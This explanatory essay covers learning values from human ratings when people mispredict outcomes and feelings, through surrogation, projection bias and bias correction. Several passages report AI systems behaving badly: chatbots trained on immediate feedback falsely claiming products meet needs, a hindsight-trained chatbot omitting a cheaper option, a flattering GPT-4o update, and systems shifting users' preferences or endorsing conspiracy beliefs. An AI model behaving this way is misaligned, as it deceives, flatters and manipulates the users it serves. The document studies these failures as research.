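|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. Customers liked hearing that a product met their needs, so training favoured chatbots that claimed this even when it was false. One chatbot recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its product table did not give that model's resolution. The error was harmful here because the false claims that raised satisfaction also led customers to buy the wrong thing. The same pattern appeared in the restaurant and course settings.

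Hindsight removed most of the reward for false claims, because customers who had bought the wrong television found out before giving feedback. The simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate. True utility under PPO was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to test two chatbots based on another model, Llama-3-8b, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Each person used one of the chatbots for a shopping task with an assigned requirement, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers measured regret by asking buyers whether they would keep or return the item.

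| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot.

These people only tested the chatbots; all the training feedback came from the simulated customers. To check whether the simulation was realistic, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The simulated customer agreed with the majority in all ten, but this is a small sample from a simple shopping task.

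Training on hindsight ratings also failed to penalize one kind of deception. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. On learning the outcome, the customer would find that it had the right racks, but not that a cheaper model had them too. A report from someone who moved to Lisbon has the same gap, because she can say how the year went but not how the year at home would have gone.

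### Wrong about the television or wrong about the feeling

The customers in these experiments were wrong about facts. Liang and colleagues use the same preferences to define the value a person expects and the value she gets, so only her beliefs about the world can be mistaken. If a customer gets the 8K television she asked for, at the lowest price, her true utility is 1. It would still be 1 if she had expected the television to make her evenings much happier but was bored with it within a few months.

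The study shows that training a system on ratings based on mistaken expectations can carry those mistakes into its behaviour and leave people worse off. It does not test whether mispredicted feelings have the same effect. The theory behind the method does not address this either. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback gets closer to the ideal as evaluators see further into the future, but the proof assumes that evaluators know how much they value what they see.

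A simulated outcome could still help with some forecasting errors. A description of her twelfth month in Lisbon that includes the commute and the tax form would give a rater a more realistic picture than her own daydream of the old town. Her second rating would be better informed, but it would still be a forecast, because she would have to imagine how that month feels, and reading about it wouldn't get her used to living there.

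Testing whether people mispredict their own feelings would require collecting ratings after a delay. Researchers could give people accurate information about several purchases or courses, let them choose, and collect ratings both on the day and six months later. They could then train one chatbot on each set of ratings and compare how satisfied new users were after another six months. Because everyone had accurate information, a difference between the chatbots would be better evidence that people had mispredicted their own reactions, although some might have been unlucky with what they chose.

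### Approval now and regret later

Evidence from deployed assistants is less controlled. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it four days later because it flattered users and endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

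That account fits the argument, but it comes from the company and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes in the update. Users may also have approved of the flattery because they enjoyed it, without making any prediction.

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead her to act against her values. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to a higher share of moderate and severe cases than of conversations overall.

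Some users did regret following the assistant. In about 50 cases, people had sent messages that the assistant drafted, often to a partner or relative, and many soon wished they hadn't. A common complaint was "it wasn't me". A later rating would have recorded their regret. But in another group of about 50, people had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that the assistant supported, and most still held them. Those people might just have given a second thumbs-up if asked again later.

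The researchers did not track users across conversations, so they can't show that the users who gave a thumbs-up were the ones who later had regrets.

### When the later rater wants different things

Delayed feedback raises a further problem if the outcome changes what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using models in which a person's preferences can change and the AI system can influence them.

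In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them, and the first showing is worth −100 by his present preferences. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later showing is worth +100 to him. If training adds up his ratings as he gives them, showing him the theories gives a positive total over any period longer than two steps. His later ratings would be sincere, like the vampires' approval in Paul's example.

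Using only his first ratings avoids this problem but creates another. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those habits even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. They call this "reward lock-in". A value model trained once on people's ratings of unfamiliar futures could similarly keep them from outgrowing their initial tastes.

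Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations. The researchers are still cautiously hopeful, because people help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it. But if a developer waits a year for the migrant's second rating and finds that living in Lisbon has changed what she wants from life, the developer still has to decide which of her two ratings to train on.

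## Modelling and correcting the errors

Suppose the developer decides that the migrant's second rating, given after her year in Lisbon, should count instead of her first. Most people who rate a year in Lisbon will never spend one there, so the developer will have many first ratings and very few second ones. The developer can either try to help raters forecast better before they answer, or accept their answers and build a model that estimates and corrects for the error.

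### Asking someone who has been there

The simplest way to help a rater is to tell them how somebody else felt in the same situation. Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson tested this in 2009 and called it surrogation, because the other person stands in for the forecaster.

In their first experiment, described in National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Some predicted how much they would enjoy the date after seeing the man's photograph and profile. Others saw only how much another student had enjoyed her date with him. Everyone then received the information they had missed, so they all went into the date knowing the same things. The forecasts based on another woman's rating were about half as far off. (The paper's abstract, reproduced by Bownds (2009), in *The surprising power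 of neighborly advice*, counts only 25 women, perhaps because the first to meet each of the eight men had no earlier rating to use.)

In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story that would supposedly reveal which of three personality types they had. The researchers told all of them that they had the least flattering type. When predicting their own reaction to that result, students who knew only how another student had felt about it erred by 63 percent less than students who had read descriptions of the types.

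Most people don't expect this to work. Even after their dates, 75 percent of the women thought the profile would have given them the better forecast. According to a grant report from the National Science Foundation, the researchers repeated the result in Korea, and people trusted reports from friends more than those from strangers, although the two were equally useful.

Gilbert and his co-authors acknowledge that surrogation works only if people react similarly enough and would otherwise forecast badly enough. A little arithmetic shows how the two conditions trade off. If people's feelings about an event have a standard deviation of *σ*, and a forecaster simply copies the report of one randomly chosen person, her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is

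*σ* × √2

With the average of *n* people's reports, it falls to

*σ* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Suppose *σ* is 1.5 points on a 9-point scale. One stranger's report then gives a typical error of 2.1 points, and the average of a hundred reports gives 1.5. Someone whose own forecasts are usually off by 3 points would do better to ask a stranger, but if she is usually off by only 1 point, she would do better to trust her own forecast, however many strangers she could ask.

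An average gives every forecaster the same number, so it can't identify who will be happier than the rest. This matters less to a developer who wants to know how good an outcome is for people in general. But if every rater sees the same single report, anything peculiar to the person who gave it becomes an error that all the raters share.

The report also has to be recent. Lambert's *Pleasure by Proxy* quotes Gilbert's warning that people are bad at remembering how happy they were, so asking how much someone liked last year's experience is not very useful. A developer would do better to ask migrants in Lisbon how they feel today than to ask returned migrants how they felt years ago.

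### What people do with the report

Raters usually know something about the situation as well as how other people felt in it. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, tested whether surrogation still works when people have both kinds of information. They asked 591 people, nearly all students, to imagine a diagnosis and predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Others read only that ten people who had lived with an unnamed condition for at least a year reported an average happiness of 6.5, the real average for ten kidney patients. A third group read both.

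| Information given | Predicted happiness | Distance from the patients' 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 3.83 | 2.67 |
| Description and patients' average | 4.36 | 2.14 |
| Patients' average only | 5.69 | 0.81 |

Respondents given only the patients' average made an error 70 percent smaller than those given only the description. For those given both, the error was only 20 percent smaller. None of the respondents went on to develop kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton had to assume that they would have been about as happy as the patients. The patients' average therefore served as the correct answer, and two of the groups had already been given it. This makes the table better evidence of how far people trust a report than of how accurate reports are.

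In a follow-up, the researchers invented a disease called piciloma, so that nobody could have heard of it, and varied how happy its sufferers had supposedly said they were. Raising the figure from 3 to 7 raised predictions by 1.90 points among people who knew nothing else about the disease, but by only 0.83 among people who had read a description of its headaches and shivers. Each extra point of reported happiness therefore moved a forecast by about half a point without the description and a fifth of a point with it. Telling people that the report came from 1,000 patients instead of 10 made no detectable difference.

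People therefore seem to discount such reports because they believe they would react differently, and a bigger survey wouldn't change that belief. Hiding the description would make raters rely on the report more, but raters who don't know which circumstance they are judging can consider only happiness. A developer who trusts the reports could instead use them directly for the part of the judgment that concerns feelings and ask raters only about the rest.

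Raters may also ignore information that they have to look up. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch review experiments on the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their tastes. In one, the effect disappeared when participants were given information about other people's choices. In another, it remained when they had to make a small effort to get that information.

### Remembering adaptation and matching states

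Another way to help raters is to remind them that feelings change. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005), in *Disability and Sunshine*, compared exercises meant to widen people's attention beyond a disability with exercises that had them think about how their feelings about past events had changed. According to Walsh and Ayton's summary, the first kind had little effect, while the second reduced the bias. This suggests the diary exercise that moderated football fans' forecasts may not help much with illness.

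Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, brought the idea closer to policy by giving 359 participants person trade-offs, which ask how many people would have to benefit from one treatment to justify giving up another. In this line of research, members of the public valued life with paraplegia significantly more highly after an exercise that encouraged them to consider their own ability to adapt.

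Raising a rating makes it more accurate only if the original was too low by at least roughly the amount of the increase. The exercise gives people no information about paraplegia but changes what they assume, so it would probably also raise their ratings of conditions to which people don't adapt.

When the error comes from a rater's passing state, the rater can make the judgment while in the same state as the person being judged. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's predictors were right on average about workers in the same state as themselves. Being in a different state distorted their guesses by 21 to 39 percent, according to the experiment's cleanest estimates. Matching states may also help with vaguer questions. In an earlier study by Van Boven and Loewenstein, people read about three hikers lost in the woods overnight and said whether hunger or thirst would be more unpleasant for the hikers.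 Those who had just exercised hard for at least 20 minutes were more likely to choose thirst.

A developer could cheaply match raters' state to the circumstance they are judging by asking for ratings of night shifts at the end of a night shift. Matching removes errors that come from rating in the wrong state, but not other errors. A tired rater can still forget that she would have different colleagues or a longer journey home.

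### When nobody has been there

All these methods rely on experience that somebody already has, and each loses something when a future is entirely new.

Surrogation loses the most because nobody can report on a world without paid work. Retired people are among the nearest substitutes, but they live among people who have jobs, and most remember having earned their leisure. Those differences could matter. Raters could still learn from retired people how it feels to have no fixed hours, but not how it feels when nobody else has them either.

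State matching fails for a related reason. An experimenter can make a rater tired in an hour but can't give her the tastes of someone who grew up without expecting to have a career. Raters could do the diary exercise for an imagined world, but they would have to invent the day themselves, so the exercise wouldn't correct for anything they left out.

The adaptation exercise is the only one that raters could do without modification, since it draws only on their own past experience. But its usefulness depends on whether people would get used to the new situation, which nobody knows.

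Pilot schemes can provide reports from people who have lived with a change that nobody had experienced before. If one town tries a shorter working week, its residents can serve as surrogates for everyone else, although they still shop and work in a country that has kept the old hours. For changes that cause people to approve of them, like the vampire's bite, these reports would not settle whose values should count.

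### Writing the error into the model

The alternative is to leave raters as they are and describe their mistakes mathematically. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for choices over time in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). In one of their examples, a person walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although another doughnut shop was closer to where she started. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to the closer shop.

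A program built on the assumption that people always carry out the best plan can't easily explain her route. Evans and his co-authors also allowed for the possibilities that she gives extra weight to immediate pleasure without foreseeing that she will, and that she has false beliefs, for instance about which places are open. Their program uses Bayesian inference to find which combinations of preference and bias would make the observed walk likely. A good explanation is that she preferred the café and gave in to temptation on the way.

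This approach can succeed when a person's behavior contains evidence of her bias, as in the doughnut shop example, where the bias affected her route as well as her destination. A rater who states a single preference for a year at home over a year in Lisbon provides no such evidence, because her answer would be the same whether she was right or wrong about how the two years would feel.

### Measuring one rater's projection bias

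Projection bias does show up if the same person answers in different states. Suppose the migrant is considering a Portuguese class in the evenings, when she will be tired. She predicts how much she would enjoy it one morning, while fresh, and again on another day in the evening. She later attends the class and reports how she liked it. She also tries a Saturday-morning session, when she is fresh.

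| Question | State when answering | Answer out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| How much will you enjoy the evening class? | Fresh | 6.6 |
| How much will you enjoy the evening class? | Tired | 5.0 |
| How much did you enjoy the evening class? | Tired | 4.0 |
| How much did you enjoy the Saturday class? | Fresh | 8.0 |

The projection formula makes her forecast a weighted average of the class's value when she is tired and its value in her present state. Adding a constant *c* allows for errors that don't depend on her state, such as forgetting the tram ride:

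forecast = (1 − *α*) × 4.0 + *α* × (value in present state) + *c*

Only her present state differs between the two forecasts, so

*α* = (6.6 − 5.0) / (8.0 − 4.0) = 0.4

When she was tired, projection could not mislead her, so the rest of the error must come from *c*:

*c* = 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0

The two forecasts alone would have shown that her state changed her answer by 1.6 points, but not which answer was more accurate. Only the report after the evening class showed that both were too high.

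The developer can now correct a forecast about something she hasn't tried. Suppose she predicts, while fresh, that she would enjoy an evening choir at 7.0, and a fresh person with her tastes would enjoy it at 8.0. Solving the formula for the choir's value when she is tired gives

(7.0 − 1.0 − 0.4 × 8.0) / 0.6 ≈ 4.7

The correction is large and sensitive to *α*. Across the range estimated from catalogue orders, 0.31 to 0.50, the corrected answer would fall from 5.1 to 4.0. Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies random error, so if she had carelessly answered 8.0 instead of 7.0, the corrected value would rise by 1.7 points. The developer also has to assume that she projects as much about choirs as about classes, and that the constant error is the same for both.

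The order of the questions can also affect the answers. For some of Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's participants, the first guess seems to have raised the second, so a developer should vary the order and leave some time between answers.

Hardly any of this is possible for a permanent change or a whole society. The migrant can give ratings both when she is rested and when she is tired, but she can't rate life in 2100 both as herself and as someone born in 2070, and she won't be alive then to report what it is like.

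### The same ratings, different values

People's values can't be inferred from the ratings without a later report or some assumption about the error. Raters choose as if an option were worth *v* + *b*, where *v* is its true value and *b* is their shared error. They would make the same choices if the option were truly worth *v* + *b* and they made no error, so both explanations fit the choices equally well.

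In the earlier example, raters chose the unfamiliar future A over the familiar future B in 38 percent of comparisons, which corresponds to a score difference of −0.5 in the Bradley–Terry formula. At least three explanations fit that figure.

| Explanation | True value of A minus B | Raters' error in A's favour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters judge correctly | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Raters distrust unfamiliar futures | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
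| Raters find unfamiliar futures exciting | −1.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

All three explanations predict the same 38 percent, so collecting more comparisons would not help the developer choose between them. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different values of the unknown quantities would produce the same data.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a much more general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward function, which is what a person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. If any planner is allowed, any behaviour fits any reward function. Someone who always picks home over Lisbon may prefer home and choose well, may prefer Lisbon but reliably choose the option she likes less, or may have no preference and pick home out of habit.

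Most people would reject the last two explanations as far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the planner and the reward function. A program for the true explanation can compute what the person does in every situation, and a few more lines can turn that into a rival explanation, such as "she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly". The rival is therefore never much more complicated than the truth, and may well be simpler, because it doesn't have to separate her mistakes from her wishes.

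The proof assumes that behaviour is the only evidence and that simplicity is the only ground for ruling out a planner. Under those assumptions, it holds even if someone has observed the person's behaviour in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers preferences has to add "normative" assumptions, which behaviour alone can't establish.

One reply is that the necessary assumptions can be modest. For the language class, it was enough to assume that the migrant's tiredness in the week she answers doesn't affect how much she will enjoy a class months later. Any change in her answer due to tiredness must then be error. Few people would dispute that assumption, and similar ones would cover the weather or the order in which a questionnaire lists the options.

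With such assumptions, the developer can identify only the part of an error that varies with something irrelevant. If raters always distrust unfamiliar futures, whether rested or tired, their distrust will look like a preference. To detect it, the developer needs calibration cases, in which the true value is known from another source. Suppose people choose unfamiliar future C over familiar future D in 38 percent of comparisons, which implies that C is 0.5 points worse, while people who have lived through both report that C is 0.5 points better. The error is −1.0 points. If the developer assumes the same error for A and B, the corrected estimate puts A 0.5 points above B instead of 0.5 below.

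The calibration case still needs a normative assumption. It replaces an assumption about raters with the assumptions that later reports are the right standard and that people distrust A as much as C. The first is a value judgment, but the developer could test the second on more futures that people have lived through.

### Learning the error from examples

A developer might try to have a program learn the error instead of describing it by hand. Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They simulated people with known biases moving around small grid worlds, and trained a neural network to imitate how those people planned. In one version, the network learned from some tasks whose rewards were already known, much like calibration cases. In another, they started from the assumption that people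 plan nearly optimally and adjusted the network from there.

Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network only approximated a planner, and the approximation lost much more accuracy than learning the planner gained. Shah and his co-authors thought that methods would need both some flexibility and some built-in knowledge of human biases.

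Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated something simpler, a single number *β* for how consistently a person picks the better option. It multiplies the difference between the scores in the Bradley–Terry rule:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

where *r* is the reward. If *β* is 0, the person chooses at random, and as *β* grows, she almost always chooses the option with the higher reward. Many earlier methods just set it to 1.

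To estimate *β*, Ghosal and colleagues gave each person four reward functions and asked for five pieces of feedback according to each. They then used the estimate to learn an unknown reward from five further answers. In simulations with very inconsistent people, this worked much better than assuming a *β* of 1, and almost as well as knowing the true *β*.

Overestimating *β* did more harm than underestimating it, because it gives too much weight to each mistake. Suppose A is 1 point better than B, but a rater picks B. If a program compares the possibilities that A is 1 point better and 1 point worse, her answer multiplies the odds of "worse" by e^*β*. That factor is 2.7 when *β* is 1 and 148 when *β* is 5, so with a *β* of 5 the program assigns almost all the probability to the wrong answer after one mistake. If *β* is too low, the program merely needs more answers to reach a confident estimate.

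Ghosal and colleagues also report that fitting *β* helped when people had systematic biases, both in simulations and with real users. This helps because a program that treats people's answers as less reliable will overreact less to their mistakes. But fitting *β* doesn't correct raters' errors about unfamiliar futures. If raters choose A only 38 percent of the time because they distrust it, A scores lower than the alternative for every positive *β*, and changing *β* changes only how much lower.

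Their calibration method also has no direct equivalent for feelings. A researcher can tell someone to act as if red squares were worth 3 points and then count her mistakes, but can't make a rater enjoy sunshine by a stated amount and then check whether she predicted it. The closest substitute is a set of later reports of how much people enjoyed it.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) analysed how far people's behaviour could depart from the standard models before a program with unlimited data inferred the wrong reward. For the kind of model that Ghosal and colleagues use, a wrong noise level is harmless because it stretches or shrinks the rewards without changing the order of the options. This is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' study, since overconfidence does most damage when there are only a few answers. A wrong assumption about how heavily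 people discount the future, however, can lead to the wrong reward. For forecasting errors, the analysis suggests that misjudging the amount of random noise is less dangerous than overlooking a systematic tendency.

Newer models can learn human mistakes in far more detail. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. The model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than older models designed for particular tasks. But predicting what people choose is different from knowing what would be good for them. A model that imitated the migrant perfectly would reproduce her choice and the errors behind it, so a developer would still have to separate those errors from her values.

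A language model could help more by predicting what people later report feeling. Trained on what people reported during a year abroad, it would act as a surrogate that combined thousands of reports and could take account of how a prospective migrant differed from the people who gave them. But people also write a great deal about what they expect to feel, and a model trained on ordinary text could learn those expectations instead. Asked about dialysis, it might predict the bad mood that healthy people expect rather than the fairly good mood that patients report. A developer could check for this by testing the model on situations for which researchers have collected both forecasts and reports, provided the results were not in its training data. For a future that nobody has experienced, the model would have only expectations and comparisons to learn from.

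### When a correction goes too far

Even a correction learned from real reports can make ratings worse if the developer applies it to the wrong cases. Suppose a developer studies minor setbacks such as rejected applications. People expect to be 2 points less happy a year later, but they report a drop of only 0.5. The developer concludes that raters exaggerate bad outcomes fourfold and tells the model to keep only a quarter of every predicted loss.

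The model then has to judge a lasting back injury. Raters expect it to lower their happiness by 3 points, but it actually lowers it by 2, so they exaggerate here too, though much less. The last row of the table shows a job that adds 0.8 points through higher pay but carries a 50 percent chance of the injury.

| Outcome | Raters' forecast | After the correction | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor setback | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
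| Back injury | −3.0 | −0.75 | −2.0 |
| Job with a 50% risk of injury | −0.7 | +0.43 | −0.2 |

The correction removes the error entirely for the minor setback. For the injury, it turns a 1-point error into a 1.25-point error in the opposite direction. Raters correctly thought the job was a bad idea, but the corrected model recommends it.

A milder correction could still do harm because, as with raters' own forecasts, a smaller error doesn't guarantee a better choice. If the model kept half of each predicted loss, it would count the injury as −1.5, which is closer to the truth than the raters' forecast. But the job would then be worth 0.8 − 0.75, or +0.05, so the model would still recommend it. To reject the job, the model has to keep more than about 53 percent of the predicted loss (0.8 / 1.5).

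People recover more from some real harms than from others. Besides Lucas's panel studies, Hiller's (2023) literature review, *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*, finds that disabled people have significantly lower wellbeing on average than non-disabled people. The Happier Lives Institute cites research in which people with chronic pain were less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments. It suggests that people can adapt at least partly to many disabilities because these don't demand constant attention, whereas depression is often on a person's mind.

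The seriousness of a condition is not a reliable guide to the right correction either. *Happily Hopeless* (2009), mentioned earlier, surveyed ostomy patients one week, one month and six months after they left hospital. Life satisfaction rose among patients with permanent ostomies but not among those with temporary ones. A correction learned from the permanent group would have wrongly predicted a rise in the temporary group. The Happier Lives Institute also describes an experiment in which people expected their dislike of someone to last longer after a bad insult than after a mild one, but it lasted longer after the mild one. A model that discounted both predictions equally would still wrongly predict longer dislike after the bad insult.

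Some errors are in the opposite direction. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* cites research by Peeters and colleagues in which patients at the onset of a disability expected their quality of life to improve more than it did. They may have raised their standards as they recovered, which would hide a real improvement in their ratings. But if they were too hopeful, an exercise that reminded them how well people adapt would have made their forecasts worse.

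Outsiders can also overestimate the importance of one need and underestimate that of another. In a study of homelessness that the Happier Lives Institute describes, charity donors thought homeless people would rate the importance of physical needs such as food at 8.84 out of 10 and psychological needs such as meaning and purpose at 6.81. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5. Lowering all the donors' estimates would have made the first slightly more accurate and the second considerably less accurate.

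A developer could reduce this danger by estimating a separate correction for each kind of outcome and testing it on outcomes left out of the estimate. A correction learned from rejection letters and exam results would have to predict how people feel after a break-up before the developer relied on it for anything more serious. If it failed for chronic pain, the developer would know to treat pain separately. For kinds of harm with no later reports, the model could try several possible corrections and check whether they lead to the same choice. In the example, the job comes out ahead if the model keeps 25 percent of the predicted loss but not if it keeps 67 percent, so the sensible next step would be to ask people who have injured their backs.
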